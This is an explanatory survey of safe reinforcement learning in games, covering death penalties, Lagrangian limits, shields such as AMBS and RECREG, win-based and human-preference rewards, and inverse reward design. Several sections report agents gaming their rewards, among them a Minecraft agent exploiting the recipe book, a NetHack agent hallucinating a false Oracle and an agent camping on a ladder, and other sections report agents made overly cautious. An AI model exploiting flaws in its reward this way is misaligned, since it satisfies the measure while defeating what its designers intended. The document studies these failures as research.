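L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multiplier λ to lower it, keeping λ at or above zero. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent trains on its ordinary reward minus λ times the cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. This makes λ the penalty for dying.

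The designer doesn't choose the size of this penalty. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives a typical rule for updating it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here J_c is estimated from recent games, and η sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the agent dies more often than the limit allows and falls while it dies less often. In the invented level with 15 monsters, the designer had to calculate that a penalty of about 7,500 points would keep the risk for the whole level near 1%. With a limit, the designer only has to specify the 1%, and training searches for a penalty that meets it. Training can also change the penalty as the agent improves and has more points to lose by dying.

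### Meeting the limit by sometimes playing recklessly

Suppose an agent can play recklessly, averaging 100 points and dying in 20% of games, or carefully, averaging 60 points and dying in 2%. If it may die in at most 5% of games, it can score more than it would by always playing carefully if it chooses between the two at random before each game. If it plays recklessly with probability 1/6, it dies in 1/6 × 20% + 5/6 × 2% = 5% of games and averages 1/6 × 100 + 5/6 × 60, or about 67 points.

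This mixture meets the limit on average, but one game in six still carries a 20% chance of death. A designer who wants no game to carry more than a 5% risk has to settle for careful play and 60 points. Averaging over levels causes the same problem. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of test tasks built in Doom, applies the limit to the average over starting positions, so an agent could make up for frequent failures from hard positions by playing safely from easy ones.

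The example also shows how the multiplier behaves. With a penalty of λ, reckless play is worth 100 − 0.2λ and careful play 60 − 0.02λ, so the agent prefers reckless play when λ is below about 222 and careful play when it is above that. Suppose λ starts at zero and η is 10. The agent plays recklessly, and each update adds 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 to the penalty. After about 150 updates, the penalty passes 222 and the agent switches to careful play. Each update then subtracts 0.3 until reckless play becomes better again. If the agent always switches at once, it ends up playing recklessly for one update in six, which is the best mixture.

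The average over these updates meets the limit, but the final agent may be the reckless one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes the method as guaranteed to reach the best policy with unlimited data, because the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best score within the limit. That claim is too strong for this example, because at λ = 222 the two policies earn the same penalised reward, so maximising it doesn't make the agent mix them in the right proportion.

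*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a high multiplier means the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce the limited quantity, which here is the chance of dying. The final multiplier of 222 means that raising the limit by one percentage point would gain about 2.2 points a game.

The multiplier responds to deaths only after they have happened. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the method doesn't ensure safety during learning, and calls finding and adjusting λ the key challenge. Deaths in training do no harm in a video game, but they can still distort the penalty. In the example, a beginner that dies in every game adds 9.5 to the penalty at each update, while an agent that never dies subtracts only 0.5. If the penalty grows so large that the agent hides, the penalty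 takes 19 times as many updates to fall as it took to rise.

### Defining and detecting the unsafe event

A death penalty and a limit on the chance of dying both require a program that can detect when the character has died. This is easy in many Atari games because the program can read the number of lives from the emulator. It is harder to detect a particular kind of death, or damage that isn't fatal.

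In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games. One rule concerns Assault, a shooting game in which the player loses a life if the gun overheats. The game treats this like any other lost life, so their program has to find the heat bar on the screen and check its colour. They found that rules based on screen images took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

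They then tested agents trained with five well-known algorithms, including DQN and IQN, in 30 runs per rule. Every agent broke 24 of the 43 rules at least once. Some rules were very demanding, such as scoring a strike with every ball in Bowling, so this result doesn't mean the agents were reckless in most games. But every agent also let the gun overheat in Assault, although the agent only had to stop firing to prevent it.

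The cost can also measure damage. In one HASARD task, the agent earns reward for descending into a cave, and its cost rises with the damage it takes from falls. A similar cost for collisions would suit CoastRunners, but the designer would have to decide how many small collisions are as bad as one large one, because the limit applies to the total cost.

### Replacing dangerous actions

A limit on average cost influences the agent through training, while shielding intervenes during play. Before the agent acts, a model predicts whether the action could lead to an unsafe state. If the risk is too high, the shield replaces the action with a safer one.

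Giacobbe and colleagues used the Atari emulator as the model. Their shield tries out actions up to five steps ahead and blocks any action that can't be followed by safe ones for that long. With 18 possible actions there are almost 1.9 million five-step sequences, though the shield usually finds a safe one quickly. Without further training, it stopped DQN and IQN agents from breaking the rules that need only a last-moment reaction, such as not overheating the gun. It can't prevent mistakes that take longer to have an effect, such as a bad throw in Bowling, which misses the pins hundreds of frames later.

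The shielded agents' average scores rose only slightly. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't prevent the violations because an agent trained on the score gains little by avoiding them.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) built a model for Pac-Man by watching how the ghosts moved in small mazes. The model leaves out the pellets, which affect the score but not the danger, so it is small enough to use for calculating the risk of each move. The shield compares each move with the safest one available. When its strictness, δ, is 0.5, it allows moves up to twice as risky, so if the safest move carries a 2% risk, the agent can also choose moves that carry up to 4%. The shielded agents had fewer safety violations and performed better than unshielded ones.

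### Shields with a learned model

When no exact model is available, the agent can learn one. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method, AMBS, on five Atari games. Their agent uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict how the game will develop. Before each action, the shield generates 512 possible continuations and estimates whether each stays safe for 30 steps, or two seconds. If fewer than 99% do, a second policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

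The table compares AMBS with plain DreamerV3 and with a version that uses an adjusted penalty. It gives the best score in any game and total violations over ten million training steps.

| Game | Plain: score | Plain: violations | AMBS: score | AMBS: violations | Adjusted penalty: score | Adjusted penalty: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 | 18,745 | 44,467 | 12,638 | 19,832 | 16,802 |
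| DoubleDunk | 24 | 877,499 | 24 | 66,248 | 24 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 2,369 | 167,933 | 2,367 | 132,147 | 2,365 | 174,217 |
| KungFuMaster | 97,000 | 427,476 | 117,200 | 10,936 | 97,200 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 | 73,641 | 145,550 | 40,147 | 1,940 | 64,679 |

AMBS reduced violations in all five games, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in KungFuMaster. Some violations are not deaths, such as stepping out of bounds in the basketball game DoubleDunk. The adjusted penalty increased violations in two games, and Goodall and Belardinelli think this may be because it is sensitive to tuning.

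The scores are much less reliable, because each agent had only one training run and the table reports its best game. AMBS scored 30 times as much as plain DreamerV3 in Seaquest. But *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method in the same game, and there the shield cut violations by about two thirds and lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different safety rules and versions of Dreamer. Still, results this far apart make a single run poor evidence that a shield raises the score.

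### RECREG

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability of ever breaking a safety rule, separately for each starting position. Like AMBS, it has one policy for scoring and a backup policy for safety. AMBS blocks an action if the scoring policy would probably break a safety rule afterwards, whereas RECREG allows the action as long as the backup policy could still keep the character safe. RECREG should therefore interrupt play less often. Goodall and Belardinelli again test on Seaquest, with five runs per method.

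Each step has its own risk allowance. If the allowances for a whole game add up to no more than 1%, and the shield estimates the risks correctly, the agent breaks the rule in at most 1% of games. RECREG also gives blocked actions a value of zero, so the agent learns to stop choosing them. The proof that this works assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise a blocked action could have a higher value than an allowed one.

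The guarantee doesn't extend to the Atari experiment. The allowance there was 1% per step in games of up to 27,000 steps, and the model was a neural network with unknown errors. The table gives the average score and the number of violations per 10,000 steps under each of two rules. The first requires the submarine to avoid being hit or running out of oxygen, and to surface only with a rescued diver on board. The second requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

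| Method | Score, first rule | Violations, first rule | Score, second rule | Violations, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DreamerV3 | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Adjusted penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

Under the second rule, both shields cut violations by more than 80% without lowering the score, while the adjusted penalty cut the score by about three quarters. Under the first rule, the differences between the shields and plain DreamerV3 are less convincing. RECREG's average score was 700 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 516, so the lead could be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the first rule closely matches good play, so training on the score already encourages an agent to follow it. AMBS's large improvement in Seaquest did not reappear.

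A shield can greatly lower the reward when safety and reward conflict. In one of the paper's driving simulations, RECREG reduced the violation rate from 0.188 to 0.021, but the average return fell from 20.6 to 7.9.

The clearest comparison comes from Mini Pacman, a small maze with one ghost, one piece of food and an exit. The agent's only reward is 1 point for the food, and the designers want it to avoid the ghost in 99% of games.

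| Method | Games in which it ate the food | Games in which it avoided the ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the score | 98.9% | 39.6% |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | 92.5% | 88.3% |
| PPO with an adjusted penalty | 97.8% | 89.1% |
| RECREG, risk estimated without a model | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| RECREG, learned model | 6.3% | 98.4% |
| RECREG, exact model | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Once the Q-learning agent has eaten the food, it can earn no more points, so it loses nothing by dying. A separate count of deaths gives it a reason to keep avoiding the ghost. Only the shield with exact knowledge of the ghost's behaviour met the target, and it also scored the most. With a learned model, the shield kept the agent almost as safe but nearly stopped it from eating. Without a model, RECREG was about as safe as PPO with an adjusted penalty but ate the food less often. A good model of the danger seems to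 matter more here than the choice between a shield and a penalty.

### Always putting survival first

Instead of setting a limit, a designer could give survival strict priority over the score. The agent would consider only the policies with the lowest possible chance of death, then pick the one with the highest score. Jansen and colleagues' shield applies a similar rule to each move when δ is 1, because it then allows only the safest moves. If one available move carries no risk, the shield is just as strict at any δ above zero and blocks every move that carries some risk.

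Strict priority works well when several policies are equally safe, since the score then decides between them. Otherwise it can stop the agent from playing. Suppose the character in the invented level can hide in a corner with no risk, or collect jewels worth 150 points with a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Strict priority makes the agent hide, however many points the jewels are worth, whereas a 1% limit would let it collect them. Small errors in the estimated risks would also override large differences in score. In an arcade game that gets harder until every player dies, all policies have a 100% chance of eventual death, so strict priority would give no protection unless the designer counted deaths over a fixed time.

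Training can produce the same excessive caution by accident. Goodall and Belardinelli tried two kinds of reward shaping in a grid game where the agent earns points by reaching coloured squares but must follow a safety rule. One kind penalised the agent for moving closer to breaking the rule. When they combined it with a fixed penalty, learning became unstable and the agent settled on the safest policy, which earned no reward. The other encouraged a quick return to the rule's starting condition and improved both safety and score. Both kinds were potential-based, a form that should leave the best policy unchanged under the conditions given earlier, so the collapse was probably a failure of learning. Goodall and Belardinelli take it as a sign that small changes to the cost or the penalty can easily upset the balance between safety and points.

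## Replacing the score with wins, human judgement or several possible rewards

A death penalty or a limit on deaths still leaves the score as part of the reward. Neither would make the CoastRunners boat finish its race, because the boat can circle the lagoon without dying. When points are a poor measure of what the designer wants, it may be better to train the agent on something else.

### Rewarding the win

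The most direct replacement for the score is a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for any other result. Scoring points then matters only if it helps the agent win. In GoldDigger, the player wins by collecting every coin, diamond and chest, so killing a monster is worth nothing unless it makes that easier.

Suppose the agent wins with probability w if it leaves a monster alone, and with probability w′ if it kills the monster and survives. Without discounting, attacking is better when (1 − p)w′ > w, so the break-even death risk is

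p* = 1 − w/w′

If killing the monster raises the chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the agent accepts a risk of dying of up to 11%. If killing it makes no difference, the agent accepts no risk. But a weak agent whose chance would rise from 1% to 2% accepts a risk of up to 50%, because it would almost certainly lose anyway and dying is no worse than any other loss. A reward for winning therefore makes an agent careful only if it already plays well.

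The effect of this reward is best known from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory and the one with more points wins. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which play better than any human, received a reward that depended only on who won. They sometimes give away points at the end of a game they are winning, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a large one.

A hypothetical choice shows how this affects risk-taking. A safe move wins by 2 points 95% of the time and loses by 2 otherwise, for an average margin of 1.8. A bold move wins by 20 points 70% of the time and loses by 10 otherwise, for an average margin of 11. An agent rewarded for the margin picks the bold move and loses six times as often as it would with the safe one. An agent rewarded for winning picks the safe move. But if that agent were otherwise sure to lose by 2 points, it would take any gamble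 that might win, however large the likely loss.

Many Go programmers believed that training on the winning margin doesn't work. They usually argued that one point can change the winner, which would make training unstable. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, found no published evidence for this belief and tested it. They changed Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final margin instead of the chance of winning. They used a 9 by 9 board instead of a 19 by 19 one to save computing time.

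In each training cycle, the program played 2,000 games against itself, and a new network learned from the recent games. The new network then played 400 games against the best earlier one and replaced it if it won at least 55%. Training stopped after 1.4 million games, when 40 cycles had passed without a replacement.

The resulting program played sensibly but not very well. Carlo Metta, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, beat it in 14 of 15 games. The program had a clear advantage several times, but in balanced positions it often tried to increase its margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. The team also compared it with SAI, their earlier program trained on wins and losses, after a similar number of games. The new program was about 1,500 Elo points weaker, which means it would be expected to win about one game in 5,600.

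The common belief is therefore half right. Training on the margin works, but in this experiment it stopped improving at a much lower level. The reward may not explain all of the difference. Pasqualini and colleagues also found that the program tended not to sacrifice a few stones for a better final result, which looks like poor learning, since such a sacrifice would increase its margin. The experiment was also a single run on a small board, and wins decided which networks were kept, so the training did not depend only on points. KataGo, another strong Go program, combines the chance of winning with a function of the margin, so a designer can use both.

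Go has no character who can die, and the experiment measured wins. The program's overreaching in balanced positions is the experiment's closest parallel to a risky attack on a monster.

The main drawback of rewarding wins is that they may be too rare to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem in Go because every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random. NetHack has no guaranteed winner, and no program in the NetHack Challenge finished the game. Agents can also fail to reach much easier goals. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained one agent that was rewarded only for entering the third of around 50 dungeon levels, and another that was rewarded only for entering the fourth. Neither ever succeeded. Discounting makes the problem worse, since with γ = 0.99 a win 1,500 steps away is worth less than a millionth of its full value.

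### Learning a reward from people

After the CoastRunners experiment, OpenAI suggested that agents could learn the goal from people. Most people try to finish the race, so an agent that copies their demonstrations would too. People can also judge the agent's play, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. OpenAI also suggested inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. However, an agent that has learned from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty may wrongly assume the same where leaving the road is dangerous.

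Imitation needs a skilled demonstrator and can't take the agent far beyond that person's level. Designers therefore often let the agent imitate people first and then improve through reinforcement learning, which brings back any fault in the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned from videos of people playing the building game Minecraft and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. It found that clicking on an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory made the item appear there without being crafted. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table that it couldn't use, and so never made a pickaxe. An agent that had watched only the first few minutes of human games, when players make their basic tools, avoided this problem.

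Judging play is easier than demonstrating it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined both methods on nine games:

1. The agent learns to imitate a few recorded games by an expert.
2. A judge compares pairs of short clips of the agent's play, each 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each screen a reward that explains these choices.
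4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, and the judge compares new clips as its play changes.

If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model assumes that the judge prefers the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the judge's choices as well as possible.

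*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) objects that learning from comparisons takes thousands of labels and constant human supervision. Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at their estimated rate of 750 an hour. In most of their experiments, however, a program chose the clip with more points, which let them check the learned reward against the real score.

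The table gives average scores for five of the games, using the simulated judge. Both agents also learned from the demonstrations.

| Game | Human demonstrator | Agent trained on the learned reward | Agent trained on the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
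| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward led to lower scores than the real one in seven of the nine games. That is still a good result for an agent that received feedback on less than 1% of its play. But the experiment measured scores and did not count deaths.

### How learned rewards changed the cost of dying

Ibarz and colleagues did not tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. Each new game continued the same endless episode. In the formula for spare lives, the agent's prospects after dying (W) were therefore close to its prospects before (V), so the agent lost almost nothing by dying. In every game except Pong, the simulated judge added a small penalty when the game ended.

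In Seaquest, where the submarine has to surface for air, this penalty was too small for the agent to learn to surface. It gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than it lost from the penalty when the game ended. The comparisons also did not capture how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth than shooting an enemy, so the small penalty may explain only part of the agent's low score.

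Human judges had the opposite effect in Montezuma's Revenge, a game set in an underground maze full of deadly traps. They marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for this, and the agent became passive. Human judgement can therefore discourage dying when the score does not, but it can also make an agent too cautious, as an oversized death penalty does. The short clips probably contributed, since a death is easy to see in 1.7 seconds, while the benefit of crossing a dangerous room may come much later. Labelling errors also contributed, because the judges mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs and this game was unusually sensitive to such mistakes.

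In Pong and Breakout, the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Breakout the agent loses a life when the ball drops, so it had much the same reason to die as the agents in Road Runner, although here the incentive came from people's judgements.

### Rewards for almost succeeding

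Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the judging stops, by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. These failures didn't last when the judge kept comparing new clips, because the judge could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it became common.

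Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe agents with learned rewards in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung for good. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped up and missed.

Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder example as a confusion between reward and value. People may prefer a clip of the agent climbing towards the key because they expect it to succeed, even though climbing earns no points. The standard method treats this preference as evidence that climbing is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps entirely by where they lead, and the method has unlimited comparisons, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. With longer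 clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

An invented version of their main example shows why a small mixture can be enough. The agent takes 98 steps on average to reach the ladder, spends one step there and loses 1 point, then takes one more step to collect a key worth 100 points and starts again. Each round lasts 100 steps and earns 99 points, or about 1 point a step. If the learned reward instead gives 5 points for every step on the ladder, a full round earns 105 points, or 1.05 a step, while staying on the ladder earns 5 a step. The agent therefore stays there and loses 1 point of true reward on every step, which is the worst possible result.

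Potential-based shaping would avoid this, because the agent would gain nothing by waiting on the ladder.

Human foresight may not explain these particular runs, though, because the frozen reward models seem to have come from experiments with the simulated judge, which looked only at points. Ibarz and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that comparisons of whole clips give only a rough idea of when the points arrived. The reward model may then spread the reward for the key over the moments just before it, and an agent could exploit that error in the same way. Marklund and colleagues themselves treat the missed jumps in Private Eye as a partly separate problem, in which the model rewarded the agent for almost catching the suspect.

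### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

The NetHack agent that found a false Oracle, described earlier, also learned from judgements, but a language model made them. Klissarov and colleagues showed Llama 2 pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens.", and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on its answers. To stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, they reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in a game. This should make it harder to gain reward by waiting on a ladder or circling a lagoon.

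Klissarov and colleagues compared how long the characters lived as well as how much they scored. An agent trained on the game's score hurried down the dungeon for the points and gold on each new level, before its character was strong enough to fight the monsters there. The agent trained only on the language model's preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and also scored more. An agent trained on both rewards had the highest score, but its character died sooner than with the preferences alone.

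This is direct evidence that a different reward can improve both survival and the score. It also shows that pursuing a high score doesn't always lead to the same behaviour, since many entries in the NetHack Challenge stayed near the surface to protect their median scores, while this agent dived too early. Changing the language model's instructions can steer the agent further. When the model was instructed to favour combat, the agent killed 150% more monsters than with the basic instructions. Klissarov and colleagues tried similar instructions for collecting gold and descending, but not for survival.

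For the Oracle task, they combined the learned reward with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time (Dharna and colleagues give 40%) with its hallucination trick. It had to survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared. While hallucinating, it then had to stay close to another monster without fighting back if it attacked. The agent therefore risked injury or death for a false success.

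Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that cause no trouble separately lead to bad behaviour together. But the task reward was already flawed, because the software checked only what the character saw. An agent trained on that reward alone never became skilled enough to find the trick, but one also trained on the learned reward did. When the researchers reworded the prompt with almost no change in meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle instead. When they counted only successes without hallucination, the agent trained with the original prompt still did well, though it succeeded less often.

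### Inferring what the designer meant

Another approach keeps the designer's reward but treats it as a clue to the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers test a reward in the situations they have in mind. The reward they choose is good evidence of what they want in those situations, but provides little evidence about anything missing from the tests.

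Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps with grass and dirt, then sends it to a place with lava. Nothing in the reward mentions lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through. Under inverse reward design, the robot considers many possible true rewards. It assumes that the probability of the designer choosing a particular proxy is proportional to

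exp(β × J)

Here J is the average true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the test situations, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to the designer's choice of proxy gives a probability for each possible true reward. A reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the tests give the robot no evidence for one over the other.

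The robot then needs a cautious way to use this uncertainty. Suppose that crossing one square of lava saves 3 points' worth of walking, and that the lava may be worth −10, 0 or 10 points with equal probability. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximised the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot assume the worst plausible reward for each square, which here is −10, so it walks around the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes such a policy as favouring states whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

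The worst case also depends on the point of comparison, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change what the designer wants. If the robot compares everything with its starting position, it tends to stay there when it is unsure. Comparing with the terrain it would have crossed in the tests worked best in the experiments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava, which here amounts to counting deaths. On new maps with 5% lava, the robot using inverse reward design entered it less often than one that optimised the reward as written. The method worked reliably when the robot could recognise each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and had not been trained to recognise lava. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain types, because the classifier could label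 lava as the target.

They also tested a case inspired by CoastRunners, in which two signals match during testing but diverge later, as points and winning can. The robot headed for a target that both signals indicated. A game agent could use the same approach to look for play that both earns points and makes progress in the race.

The method is less suited to preventing most of the deaths described so far. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says it aims to avoid problems that a wrong proxy causes in new environments, but the CoastRunners agent circled the lagoon on the same course where it trained. If the agent assumes that the score leads to good behaviour on that course, it will treat circling as evidence of what the designer wanted. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify the race they had imagined, without the lagoon, as the test situation.

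Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that is cautious about everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold if the designer had never mentioned one, and they suggest asking the designer in such cases. In a game, such an agent might refuse to explore new levels. The method also requires the robot to solve many planning problems, and their version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which would be hard to arrange for a game like NetHack.

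### Training for the worst plausible reward

Reward-robust training does not try to infer what the designer meant. The designer specifies a set of rewards close to the original one, and the agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst reward in the set:

maximise over policies π the lowest J(π, r) for any reward r in the set

One way to do this is to train an adversary that searches for the worst reward while the agent learns to perform well under it. Liu and colleagues found that much of the adversary's search is wasted on changes that don't affect the agent's choices. Suppose two actions lead from one state to the same next state and have rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. Changing these to 0.7 and 0.5 doesn't affect the choice between the actions, since the difference is still 0.2. Potential-based shaping produces many such changes, and an adversary with noisy estimates can keep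 moving between them without making the agent's task harder.

To solve this, they group all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and keep one representative of each group. They prove that this leaves the worst-case return of every policy unchanged. In larger tasks, a network learns which potential to subtract from the original reward, and the agent then trains with PPO. This needs no separate adversary, because for some sets of rewards the worst-case problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. The bonus helps because an agent that spreads its choices loses less if the reward for any one action is wrong.

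The table gives the average game scores of agents trained with this bonus, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Game | Standard robust training | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 604 ± 69 | 832 ± 49 |
| Pong | 14.4 ± 2.2 | 16.1 ± 1.4 |

The improvement in Seaquest is clear, but the intervals for Pong overlap. A second version, which keeps the agent close to a reference policy instead of rewarding randomness, had similar results. Both comparisons measure the benefit of removing redundant rewards, not of robust training over ordinary training. The Seaquest score of 832 is also far below the human demonstrator's 74,374.

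Liu and colleagues tested wrong rewards only on simulated robots. In one test, they altered the training reward so that walking backwards could also earn reward, then measured performance on the original reward. With a large alteration, a two-legged robot averaged −188 with the new method and −260 without it, and did not walk well in either case.

None of these experiments counted deaths, and the method could increase or reduce them. An agent that keeps its choices random may step into a monster by accident, as some of the GoldDigger agents seem to have done. The theory also covers tasks that never end. Grześ showed that in a game that ends at death, the potential at death has to be zero, or subtracting it will change the penalty for dying.

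Robust training also leaves the designer to decide how bad death is. Suppose the designer of the invented level is unsure whether the penalty for dying should be zero, 485 points or something in between. For any policy that sometimes dies, the worst reward in this set is the one with the 485-point penalty. The agent therefore behaves as if the designer had chosen that penalty, and it hides in the corner if collecting jewels is dangerous enough.
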